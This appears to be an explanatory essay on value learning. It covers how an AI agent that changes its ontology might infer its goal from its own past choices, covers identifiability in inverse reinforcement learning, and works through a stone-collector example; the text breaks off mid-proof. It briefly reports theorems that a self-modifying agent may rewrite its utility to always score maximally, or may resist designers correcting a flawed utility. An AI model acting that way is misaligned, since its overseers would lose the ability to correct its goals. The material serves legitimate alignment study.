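# Why an agent that gains new options may act differently although its fitted utility matches its past choices

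## Fitting a utility to one's own past choices, and the problem of new options

Theorists usually describe an artificial agent's goal with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The outcomes belong to the agent's ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. An agent that later learns better physics may find that its new ontology lacks the things its goal was about. On 18 November 2015, Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that such an agent could work out a new goal by studying its past decisions.

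Armstrong's example was an agent that wants as much diamond as possible and believes in something like the physics of ancient Greece. It thinks a diamond is a certain kind of shiny crystal, so it piles up such crystals. Then it learns quantum physics, and its old idea of a diamond no longer applies. Armstrong suggested that the changed agent replay the earlier agent's decisions and look for a utility function, stated in quantum terms, that explains them. A fitted utility is one under which the earlier agent would have made those same choices.

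Armstrong thought the method might usefully extend the original motivation to the new picture of the world, and wrote that it would at least guarantee similar behaviour in similar circumstances. The main difficulty he saw was that an agent that understands quantum physics knows far more ways to affect the world, so its option set, the actions or plans it knows of and can carry out in a given situation, is far larger. He counted this among the usual problems of inferring goals from behaviour, along with noise and partial knowledge. Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the field, objected that the method only moves the hard part of the translation into the behaviour model, the assumption about how goals, beliefs and mistakes together produce choices.

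A longer record of the earlier agent's choices can average out noise, but it doesn't cover new options, because it includes only choices among things that agent knew how to do. Armstrong later gave this point more weight in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He described gains in capability as changes to an agent's model of the world that make it better able to influence the world. He expected things to go "hideously wrong" if the model changes while the goal keeps its old naive definition.

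### Why an agent would want to keep its goal

The proposal assumes that the agent wants to carry over its old goal. The standard argument that capable agents will want this comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). An agent that can rewrite its own software will consider how each rewrite would affect its future actions. If a rewrite changes its goal, all those actions will serve the new goal, which is usually a loss by the agent's present standards. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning books, it will work against its original goal.

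Omohundro allowed for three exceptions, none of which resembles a change of physics. An agent might have an odd utility function that refers to its own stored copy, such as one that rewards the agent if that copy is the number zero. It might delete parts of a very large utility function to save storage, if it expects never to need them. Or it might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would hurt it, and show this to its rivals so that they leave it alone.

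Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into theorems. At each step their agent picks an action in the world and also picks its own next policy (a policy is a rule that says what an agent does in each state) or its own next utility function. It values a plan by the expected sum

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u(h_k)\right]$$

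Here $h_k$ is the history of actions and perceptions up to step $k$, and the function $u$ gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The outcome depends on which $u$ is used in the sum and whether the agent foresees that a rewritten self will act differently.

Everitt and colleagues use the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. An agent they call hedonistic scores each future step by the utility function it will hold at that step. It types the command, because its discounted sum of utilities then reaches the maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$ however badly it plays afterwards. An agent that scores the future by its current utility function but fails to foresee how the replacement would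 change its play is indifferent to typing the command, so it may ruin its play by accident. An agent they call realistic also uses its current utility function, but it predicts that it would lose games after the replacement, so it doesn't type the command.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, at least along the histories that occur. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges the future by its current utility function. They also point out that if the designers wrote the utility function badly, such an agent will resist attempts to correct it.

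Not everyone accepts that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent that drops its goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time it fails to take the means, it no longer has the goal. A critic in the online discussion of the paper answered with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and knows that she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. The critic thinks Marian errs on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but doesn't press the button. Another commenter traced the disagreement to the formula an agent uses to sum future value. One kind of agent measures that value by today's goal, and another measures it by whatever goal it has at each later time. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues shows that an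 agent will preserve its goal only in the first case, so it applies only to agents that have been built to use today's goal.

The theorem also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this assumption and calculated the worst case. If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by a small amount $\epsilon$, its loss after $t$ steps of possible self-modification can grow like $\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$, up to a maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that expression starts at 0.01 and reaches the maximum of 10, which is all the value available, at step 67. If the agent instead chooses perfectly but by a slightly wrong utility function, its loss never exceeds $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.2 for the same values. The loss from slightly wrong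 beliefs about the environment also does not build up over time.

That last result does not apply to an agent whose physics was wrong, because an agent that changes its ontology has a worse problem than a slightly wrong belief.

### When the current utility has nothing to say about the new world

In the models of both Everitt and Tětek, the utility function $u$ takes histories of actions and perceptions, each drawn from a fixed, finite set. Whatever the agent learns about physics, its next history is still a string of the same symbols, so $u$ still returns a number. But a goal about diamonds may no longer be well defined after the agent learns new physics, because the goal refers to things in the world that the agent can identify only through its ontology.

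De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its original goal is not well-defined in the new one. The agent cannot plan towards the goal until it resolves the crisis. His example is an agent with classical physics whose goal is to hold a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. A quantum ontology may not include atoms among its basic objects, so the agent has no obvious way to score a state of the world.

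De Blanc also considered defining the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives, since the set of possible perceptions stays the same when the agent's theory changes. He found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a signal inside the agent is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. His own remedy translates states between the ontologies but holds the agent's set of actions fixed.

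The reference article *Ontology identification* works through the diamond case in more detail, using a program that represents each carbon atom by the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the sixes whose list holds exactly four other sixes. This defines diamond precisely in a world of indivisible atoms. But if the agent learns nuclear physics, and its best model of the world now contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no sixes, the count is zero however much diamond there is.

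The goal-preservation argument fails here. A realistic agent compares possible rewrites by predicting the future each would produce and scoring those futures with its current utility function. If that function gives the same score to every future the agent now believes in, all rewrites tie, and if it gives no score at all, the agent can't compare them. The agent may fully satisfy the condition of Everitt and colleagues and still have no reason to prefer a successor that collects diamonds to one that collects sand.

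The common-sense repair is to have the agent count nuclei with six protons, since that is what carbon atoms were all along. The article calls this step utility rebinding and notes that nobody has a general formula for it. Even in this easy case, the old goal doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons, and the earlier agent had no concept of a neutron.

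### Reading a goal off behaviour

Armstrong gets around the missing translation by going back to what the agent did. He borrows inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. A reward function is the step-by-step form of a utility function. The agent collects some reward at each step and maximises the discounted sum. In an example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an expert demonstrates routes through a city. The learner does not know what the expert values, perhaps speed or quiet streets, so it searches for the reward function that best explains the routes.

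A simpler method would be to copy the routes, but Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why one might want the reward instead. A copied policy is tied to the conditions under which the expert demonstrated it. The transition law gives the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. If it changes, for example because a robot arm has to push a heavier object or the road is icy, the copied movements may fail, while a learner that has the expert's reward function can work out new ones. Using a reward function from one environment to choose actions in another is called transfer.

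Several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, so the demonstrations alone may not single out the right one. Researchers discuss this as a question of identifiability, the extent to which a given kind of data determines a single utility or reward function. Everitt and colleagues mention an extreme case: any policy is optimal under a utility function that gives maximum utility whenever the latest action agrees with that policy. An agent that fitted such a function to its past choices would account for all of them without learning anything about diamonds.

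Villin and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by letting the learner choose the conditions for the expert's next demonstration, so that each one is as informative as possible. The changed agent cannot do this because its expert is its own earlier self, which no longer exists, and whose record of choices ended when the agent learned the new physics.

An agent that copied its old policy would behave as before even with new options, because that policy contains only actions the earlier agent knew. A fitted utility function ranks every outcome it covers, including outcomes nobody had in mind when fitting it. This is the reason to fit one, but it also means the agent can rank a new option above the ones it used to choose and so act differently than it did in the past.

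### The stone collector

For example, a collector of stones once described its finds only as better or worse shiny stones. It has since learned chemistry and optics, and in its new ontology each option has two properties, the grams $x$ of diamond lattice it yields and its sparkle $y$ on some suitable scale. Three options were available before the collector learned this, and two exist only because of what it learned.

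| Option | What the collector gets | Lattice $x$ | Sparkle $y$ | Known to the earlier agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the finest natural stone | 3 | 3 | yes |
| B | a middling natural stone | 2 | 2 | yes |
| C | a poor natural stone | 1 | 1 | yes |
| D | dull lattice from a press | 10 | 0 | no |
| E | cut glass | 0 | 12 | no |

The record is as clean as a record can be. Whenever A, B and C were on offer, the earlier agent took A. The changed agent looks for a fitted utility among the functions

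$$U(x, y) = wx + vy, \qquad w + v = 1,$$

where $w$ and $v$ are weights between 0 and 1. A high $w$ means that the collector cares mostly about lattice, and a high $v$ that it cares mostly about sparkle. In the natural stones the two properties always came in equal amounts, and the earlier agent had no words with which to tell them apart.

Economists encountered a version of this problem in studying consumer choice. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, quote Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 complaint that traditional theory replaces the consumer's utility function with a new one when a new good appears. According to Lancaster, even a full map of preferences among the old goods "provides absolutely no information about the new preference map", which he thought made the theory remarkably empty.

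The stone collector is in a slightly better position because D and E combine the same two properties as the old options in new proportions. Any pair of weights the collector settles on therefore gives each new option a value. Its past choices could in principle bear on the new options if the collector can learn something about the weights from those choices.

Karni and Vierø built a theory of what persists when a decision maker discovers new acts or new consequences. They define a state of the world as a full list of which consequence each act would have. Two acts with two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act instead raises it to eight. After either kind of discovery, their decision maker keeps its attitude to risk among the old consequences and its view of how likely the old events are relative to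 one another. These conditions tie the old rankings together, but they do not determine where a wholly new consequence, such as a lump of dull lattice for the collector, belongs in the ranking.

### Two meanings of "similar circumstances"

Armstrong's claim that the method would guarantee similar behaviour in similar circumstances can be read in two ways. Circumstances can be similar because the surroundings are the same, such as the same hillside with the same stones and weather, or because the agent knows of the same options. The two usually go together, but learning can give an agent new options while its surroundings stay the same. A person who has just learned to drive stands at the same front door as last month, with the same car outside, but can now drive it.

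The guarantee holds almost by definition if the collector again has only options A, B and C. The fitted utility ranks A highest, so the changed agent chooses A again, barring ties and provided that it expects the same results from each option as the fit assumed. But if only the surroundings are the same, the collector on its old hillside now has five options. It has never chosen among those five before, so the fit did not test any utility function against that choice.

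The easy reading seldom applies, because the collector cannot unlearn the press. Its old option set returns only when outside circumstances remove the new options, for instance if the press breaks down and the glass runs out. On ordinary days D and E are available, and a more realistic agent would have thousands of new options, many in situations where the earlier agent saw no choice to make. Armstrong's guarantee is therefore strongest in situations that the changed agent will hardly ever meet again.

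The changed agent need not go on as before. If it always took A, whatever else it could do, its behaviour would match the past perfectly, but it would gain nothing from its knowledge of chemistry. The earlier agent settled for natural stones because it knew of nothing else. If lattice was its goal all along, the press serves that goal much better, and a method that kept the agent on the hillside would fail the goal it was supposed to rescue.

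## Modelling what the earlier agent knew

Before the changed agent can fit a utility function, it needs a record of what the earlier agent chose, what that agent believed would follow from each option, and which options it thought were possible. The changed agent needs the record of those beliefs even though it now has better information about the outcomes and options. The stone collector example shows what goes wrong if it keeps only the choices.

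### When ignorance looks like dislike

The physics behind the press and the cut glass held all along, so D and E were physically possible on every day that the earlier agent took A. Suppose the changed agent therefore treats each of those days as a choice among all five options. Because the weights add up to 1, A is always worth 3, while D is worth $10w$ and E is worth $12v$. If the earlier agent really preferred A to both, then

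$$10w \le 3 \;\Rightarrow\; w \le 0.3, \qquad 12v \le 3 \;\Rightarrow\; v \le 0.25.$$

The two weights can then add up to at most 0.55, but they have to add up to 1, so no utility of this form fits. If we drop that requirement, the only weights that satisfy every comparison are zero and zero, which describe a collector that doesn't care about stones at all.

The agent can at least tell from the contradiction that something is wrong. If the collector had learned about the press but not about cut glass, it would have found no contradiction. Any $w$ up to 0.3 would have fit, and it would have concluded that it had always cared mostly about sparkle. If it had learned only about cut glass, it would have found $w$ to be at least 0.75 and concluded that it had cared mostly about lattice. It would have reached either conclusion only because the earlier agent hadn't heard of an option.

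A participant in the online discussion of *how an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* applied the mistake to humans. An alien that sees us pass up the profitable trades all around us might conclude that we don't want to be rich. Another participant suggested pointing out a trade to someone and seeing whether they take it, but admitted that it is hard to tell what a person has noticed.

Allowing for random error doesn't solve the problem either. A common behaviour model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that an agent picks an option of value $U$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, so a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Suppose the changed agent fits $\beta$ along with the weights, still with all five options on the list. For every allowed pair of weights, A is worth less than the average of the five, so raising $\beta$ above zero makes the recorded choices less likely.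 The best fit is therefore $\beta = 0$, which describes a collector that has no preferences and takes A one time in five, even though the actual collector took A every time.

If the changed agent limits the list to A, B and C, the options the earlier agent knew, some utility functions fit again, although those choices can't separate lattice from sparkle. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied the same kind of error in a robot that learns from human feedback but is wrong about which options the human had. Under certain conditions the error did no harm on average, while other versions did a lot. They suggest that a robot might look for feedback that makes no sense given its list of options, then check the list with the human. The collector's contradiction would trigger such a check, but the versions with only the press or only the glass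 would not.

### Taylor's objection

The shorter list fixes the stone example because the example is small. Taylor objected in November 2015 that, in the general case, the method only moves the hard part of the translation elsewhere. She reasoned that the earlier agent's errors would be strangely correlated. To explain them, the behaviour model would probably have to describe the agent's original ontology and how it relates to the agent's goals in the new ontology.

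The collector's errors are correlated in the way she meant. It overlooked the press every day, where a careless agent might overlook it only now and then, and it also overlooked every other way of getting lattice that doesn't start with finding a stone. To predict which options such an agent will miss, the changed agent has to know which concepts the earlier agent had.

Some of this information doesn't need translating. If the earlier agent logged the plans it considered, the changed agent can read the old option set from the log. The old beliefs are harder to use. Suppose the hillside also held quartz, which sparkles a lot but has no diamond lattice, and the earlier agent sometimes took quartz over a diamond. The log would record its belief that the quartz was the better shiny stone. It may have wanted sparkle and chosen well, or wanted lattice and mistaken quartz for diamond. The behaviour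 model has to count the choice as a success or a mistake, which requires assuming what "shiny stone" stood for. But the changed agent was fitting a utility to find that out.

Armstrong replied that he hoped to extend the old preferences beyond a direct translation, so that the changed agent might arrive at a reasonable goal in quantum terms even if no quantum concept corresponds exactly to the old idea of diamond. This is easier to achieve than an exact translation, but it still requires a behaviour model, and a different model may give a different extension. In his 2022 interview on AXRP, Armstrong said that a concept can sometimes be extended in one clear way and sometimes in several.

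### A planner for every reward

Two years after the exchange with Taylor, Armstrong helped to prove how much inferring an agent's preferences depends on the behaviour model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. They assume that an observer already knows the agent's policy $\pi$, and therefore what it does in every state, so watching for longer can't help. The observer looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$.

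They show that every possible reward function belongs to some pair that explains the policy, because any reward function can be combined with a planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$. So without assumptions about the planner, the observer learns nothing about the reward. If it picks a compatible reward function and maximises that, it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

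The table below applies their constructions to the collector, where $U$ is the utility function that weights lattice and sparkle equally. Every pair explains why the earlier agent took A from among A, B and C. The last two columns give the choice of a changed agent that adopts only the utility from each pair and always picks the option with the highest value.

| Planner of the earlier agent | Its utility | New choice from A, B, C | New choice from all five |
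|---|---|---|---|
| picks the best option | $U$ | A | E |
| picks the worst option | $-U$ | C | C |
| takes A whatever its utility | zero for everything | no preference | no preference |
| picks the best option | 1 for taking A, 0 otherwise | A | A |

With the reversed pair, the changed agent does the opposite of what it used to do, even on the old hillside with only the old options. Armstrong's guarantee of similar behaviour in similar circumstances therefore holds only if the utility fits and the planner assumed in the fit resembles the planner that the changed agent will use.

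Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out a sensible pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce an indifferent planner with zero reward, or a reward for doing whatever the policy does, so these degenerate pairs are among the simplest available. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs, so a sensible pair and its reverse are about equally simple. Including the program's running time in the measure doesn't change the result.

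They also argue, without proof, that the pair people would consider right is more complicated than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone who already knew the right pair could design a language in which it has the shortest name.

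### Reading the old code

The theorem is about an observer who has only the policy. A changed agent may also have its old source code, and Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which code makes a difference. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one possible hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and judge from his behaviour that he will. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but someone who reads the code can tell which one is written to win money.

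Armstrong explains in the post *Figuring out what Alice wants* that this avoids the theorem because programs with the same policy can differ internally. It still requires assuming that what the program internally marks as better is what the agent really prefers, which observation can't establish. That assumption seems mild for an agent that engineers built around an explicit utility function. If the collector's old code scores each stone and takes the one with the highest score, the agent can immediately rule out the reversed and indifferent planners.

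It still has to find out what the score measures. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading the code works only if its variables mean what their names suggest, and a change of ontology puts this in doubt. The collector's code contains a score for shiny stones but no variable for lattice. A commenter on Armstrong's post raised a similar difficulty, asking how an AI that takes its values from a person's mental maps, without also copying the maps, would translate those values into values about its own maps. Armstrong answered that concepts have clear central cases and vague edges, and that the AI should treat preferences as strong in the centre and weaker towards the edges. For the collector, the finest natural stone is a central case, while dull lattice and cut glass are near the edges. Armstrong's answer gives the least guidance about the new options, which are the ones the collector most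 needs help with.

I think an agent that can read its own code mostly doesn't need to fit its behaviour if the code contains an explicit utility function. Its old choices followed from that function together with its beliefs and planner, so they add no information about the goal beyond what is already in the code. The record of those choices is still useful for connecting the old labels to the world. For example, the changed agent can return to the stones it used to call "fine", measure them, and find three units of lattice and three of sparkle.

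The agent can also run the old code on things it never encountered, such as a picture of cut glass. The old code might well score the glass above every natural stone, because a picture mainly shows sparkle. The agent then has to decide whether it wanted glass all along or was easy to fool, which is the same problem it had with the quartz.

The case for fitting is stronger if the old agent was a trained neural network with no separate utility function to read. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes to avoid guessing the planner by collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and learning from those examples how to infer rewards from behaviour. An agent could do this with a working copy of its earlier self if it could set the copy's goals. It would learn how its old self turned goals into actions, but only for goals its old self could understand.

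### Small errors in the behaviour model

Even a good behaviour model will be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which errors matter for three standard models. The first is Boltzmann rationality, which in sequential problems applies to the long-run value of each action. The second assumes perfect choice, and the third assumes the agent gets a bonus for keeping its actions random.

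A wrong $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model is harmless because doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward. The inferred reward is off by a constant factor but still ranks all policies correctly. A wrong weight on the bonus for randomness is harmless for a similar reason. If the observer only needs to know which policies are best, the Boltzmann model also works for any agent that takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. The model of perfect choice tolerates no errors.

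Errors in the discount factor or the transition law are much worse. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the observer has the discount factor or the transition law even slightly wrong, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and the reward function assigns 1,000 to red and −1,000 to blue. These rewards cancel on average, so they don't affect behaviour. But if the probabilities are really 51% for red and 49% for blue, they average 20, which may outweigh everything else the agent cares about. An observer with slightly wrong probabilities can therefore infer a reward function that is far from the true one.

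These are worst-case results. The collector's utility functions contain only lattice and sparkle with fixed weights, so they can't include large amounts that cancel. An agent that searches a richer family of functions lacks this protection. Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed policy can cause a large error in the reward. This worries me less, because their proof uses only agents that are almost indifferent between everything, and they expect such agents to be rare.

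The result about the transition law matters for Armstrong's proposal because the earlier agent planned with the physics it believed in. If the changed agent explains the old choices using quantum mechanics, it puts the wrong transition law into the behaviour model, and the error isn't small. If it stored its old beliefs and discount factor, it can use the right values. Even then, the theorems don't quite cover its case, since they assume that the observer and the observed agent share the same set of states, and a change of ontology replaces that set.

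More recent work mostly agrees with this. Villin and colleagues found that when an expert acts on a reward close to the true one, as a slightly mistaken person might, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert performs. They also found that a wrong guess about the expert's randomness only rescales the reward. But their framework excludes experts that never vary their choices, such as the collector. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a method with the wrong behaviour model still returns a well-defined reward, which may not be the agent's own. So the changed agent can't take a well-defined reward as a sign that its behaviour model was right.

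Economists have long tried to infer people's beliefs along with their preferences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work and compares it with similar work in machine learning. In the economists' standard model, choices look random because the person choosing sees something that the observer doesn't. The changed agent has the opposite problem because, as the observer, it knows about the press, which the earlier agent did not.

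Behaviour alone can leave an agent's beliefs uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects correctly. Two different models of the world that the AI might be using both fit everything an observer has seen. Then a separate drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. In one model, the first treatment now works for 20% of patients and the second for 80%, while in the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even knowing what it is trying to achieve. A changed agent that kept only a list of its old choices would face the same uncertainty about its own past beliefs, so it also needs to have stored its old model of the world.

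## Finding which utilities fit the past and what they leave open

Many utility functions will usually fit the earlier agent's choices, even if the changed agent has an unlimited record of those choices, has stored its old model of the world, and knows exactly how the earlier agent turned goals into choices. Some differences between these functions never matter, but others determine what the agent does with its new options.

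### The utilities that fit the stone collector

In every natural stone, the lattice $x$ and the sparkle $y$ were equal, so the weights drop out:

$$U(x, x) = wx + vx = (w + v)\,x = x.$$

A is therefore worth 3, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1, whether the collector cares only about lattice ($w = 1$), only about sparkle ($w = 0$) or about both. Seeing it choose among more natural stones wouldn't narrow the range of possible weights, because each stone would be worth its own $x$ under all of them. The collector's mistakes wouldn't narrow the range either, because a Boltzmann-rational collector with $\beta = 1$ would take A about 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%, whatever its $w$. But D can be worth anything from 0 to 10, and E anything from 0 to 12, depending on $w$.

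More functions fit if the changed agent considers utilities other than weighted sums. A utility equal to the smaller of $x$ and $y$ fits, and so does one equal to the larger, since both equal $x$ for a natural stone. D and E are worthless under the first utility but worth 10 and 12, respectively, under the second.

A utility of 1 for taking the largest natural stone on offer and 0 for anything else also fits, since the collector always took A. An agent that adopted this habit-keeping utility would ignore the press, the cut glass and every later invention, however much lattice or sparkle they offered. If the earlier agent had sometimes made mistakes, and had taken B more often than C when it did, this function would not fit, because it values B and C equally. But changing the function to give natural stones their old values of 3, 2 and 1, and everything else 0, makes it fit any record of choices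 among natural stones, with or without mistakes.

Researchers have known about such solutions since they began working on inverse reinforcement learning. Stuart Russell pointed out in 1998 that the problem has no unique answer. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), he and Andrew Ng worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the function that is zero everywhere, because it makes all policies equally good.

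### When the data are enough for a given use

An observer doesn't always need to know which of the fitting functions is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give an exact test for this. They describe a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns the data it would give rise to, such as the policy of an agent that maximises it. They describe the intended use as a function $g$ that takes a reward function and returns whatever the observer wants to compute, such as the best policy in some environment. The data are enough for the use if, for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$,

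$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

In words, any two reward functions that agree on the data must also agree on the use.

For the collector, $f$ returns its choice from A, B and C. If $g$ returns the same choice, the condition holds trivially, which is why Armstrong's guarantee is safe when the old option set comes back. The condition fails if $g$ returns the choice from all five options, because collectors with $w = 1$ and $w = 0$ have identical past choices, but the first would now take the pressed lattice and the second the cut glass.

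Skalse and colleagues also show that anything computed from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data. A better algorithm therefore can't recover information missing from the collector's record, but a different kind of data might provide it. If each of two sources rules out reward functions that the other allows, the two together leave fewer reward functions than either does alone.

### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

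In the general theory, a reward function assigns a number $R(s, a, s')$ to each transition, in which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in state $s'$. One can change these numbers in several ways without changing what the agent does.

The best known is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Pick any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and set

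$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any history that starts in state $s_0$, the discounted sum becomes

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R'(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \sum_{t \ge 0} \left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right]$$

$$= \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_0).$$

All the other $\Phi$ terms cancel in pairs. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential of 5 for the hillside, the collector gains 4.5 when it arrives there and loses 5 one step later, which is worth 4.5 at the time of arrival. The agent can't change where it starts, so every plan loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

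This calculation doesn't depend on the transition law or on which actions the agent knows, so shaping is also harmless for a changed agent, however many new options it has. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes that preserve an agent's preferences among all possible gambles over histories from the same start. Any other change reverses or creates at least one preference, though perhaps only about a gamble the agent will never face.

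Shaping depends on the discount factor. If the earlier agent used $\gamma_1$ and the changed agent uses $\gamma_2$, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and each arrival in a state $s'$ adds an extra reward of $(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,\Phi(s')$. If the discount factor moves from 0.9 to 0.99, the extra reward is $-0.09\,\Phi(s')$, which can outweigh everything the agent cared about because $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large. The changed agent avoids this problem if it keeps its old discount factor.

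Another way to alter the reward is to move it between the possible results of an action. If digging sometimes turns up a stone and sometimes doesn't, one can raise the reward for finding a stone and lower the reward for finding nothing, so long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this $S'$-redistribution. It covers every change from $R_1$ to $R_2$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl(R_2(s, a, s') - R_1(s, a, s')\bigr) = 0,$$

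where $\tau$ is the transition law. An agent that maximises expected reward is indifferent to such changes, because only the averages enter its plans. A transition with probability zero adds nothing to the average, so its reward can be any number.

The agent's past choices also don't constrain rewards in states it couldn't reach. With the actions it knew, the earlier collector could never have stood beside a press that had just made ten grams of diamond. It never had to choose what to do there, so any reward for what happens there fits its past choices.

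### How much each kind of behaviour determines

Skalse and colleagues use these changes to determine exactly what an observer can learn from unlimited data when the behaviour model is right. This depends on whether the agent makes mistakes.

Their Theorem 3.2 covers an agent that chooses perfectly and, where several actions tie for best, takes each of them some of the time. Its policy determines only which actions are best in each state. To build another reward function that fits, one can pick any number as the value of each state, then set the rewards so that the best actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short by any amount. The condition about ties rules out the zero function unless the agent takes every action, which the collector didn't. Without that condition, an action the agent never took might have been as good as the one it did take, so the zero function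 would fit again.

Theorem 3.3 covers the Boltzmann-rational agent and the agent with a bonus for randomness. For both, the policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution. An agent that errs in a known way thus gives away more than a perfect one, because it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In a single choice between A and B, for example,

$$\ln \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \beta\,\bigl(U(A) - U(B)\bigr),$$

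so an observer who knows $\beta$ can read off how much better A is. This would rule out a function that values A at 3 and B at 2.9, which a perfect chooser's record allows. It still wouldn't separate lattice from sparkle.

Both theorems assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, but a real record contains only what the agent did in the states it reached. The two kinds of agent that make mistakes try every action now and then, so with unlimited time they visit every state they can reach. Theorem 3.4 shows that, for these agents, such a record also leaves the rewards of all unreachable transitions undetermined.

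A perfect agent also never visits some states that it could have reached. The rewards there can vary a great deal, but they can't be so high that the agent should have gone. Its past choices therefore put an upper limit on the value of an option it knew about and passed over, but not on the value of one it didn't know about. Treating D and E as if the collector had passed them over led to the contradiction described earlier.

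Richer data would narrow the set of utilities that fit. Skalse and colleagues show that if the earlier agent had compared short stretches of history with each other, making Boltzmann-distributed mistakes, unlimited comparisons would determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Transitions that were impossible under the old transition law could still have any reward.

### When the transition law changes

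The free parts of the reward had no effect on behaviour in the old environment, so they cause no trouble while the agent stays there. Skalse and colleagues note that if the observer uses the fitted reward in a new environment that leads to very different states, there can be no guarantee, and the result depends mostly on which fit the learning method happens to select. The collector is in this position with the press and the glass. Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 shows that the fitted reward can fail just as badly when every state is familiar and only the probabilities have changed.

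Let $R_1$ be any true reward function, and let the transition law change from $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$. For any choice of numbers $L(s, a)$, one for each state and action where the two laws differ, some reward function $R_2$ fits the old data exactly as well as $R_1$ and has expected reward $L(s, a)$ under the new law.

The proof takes one state and action at a time and treats the rewards of the possible next states as unknowns. They have to satisfy two linear equations:

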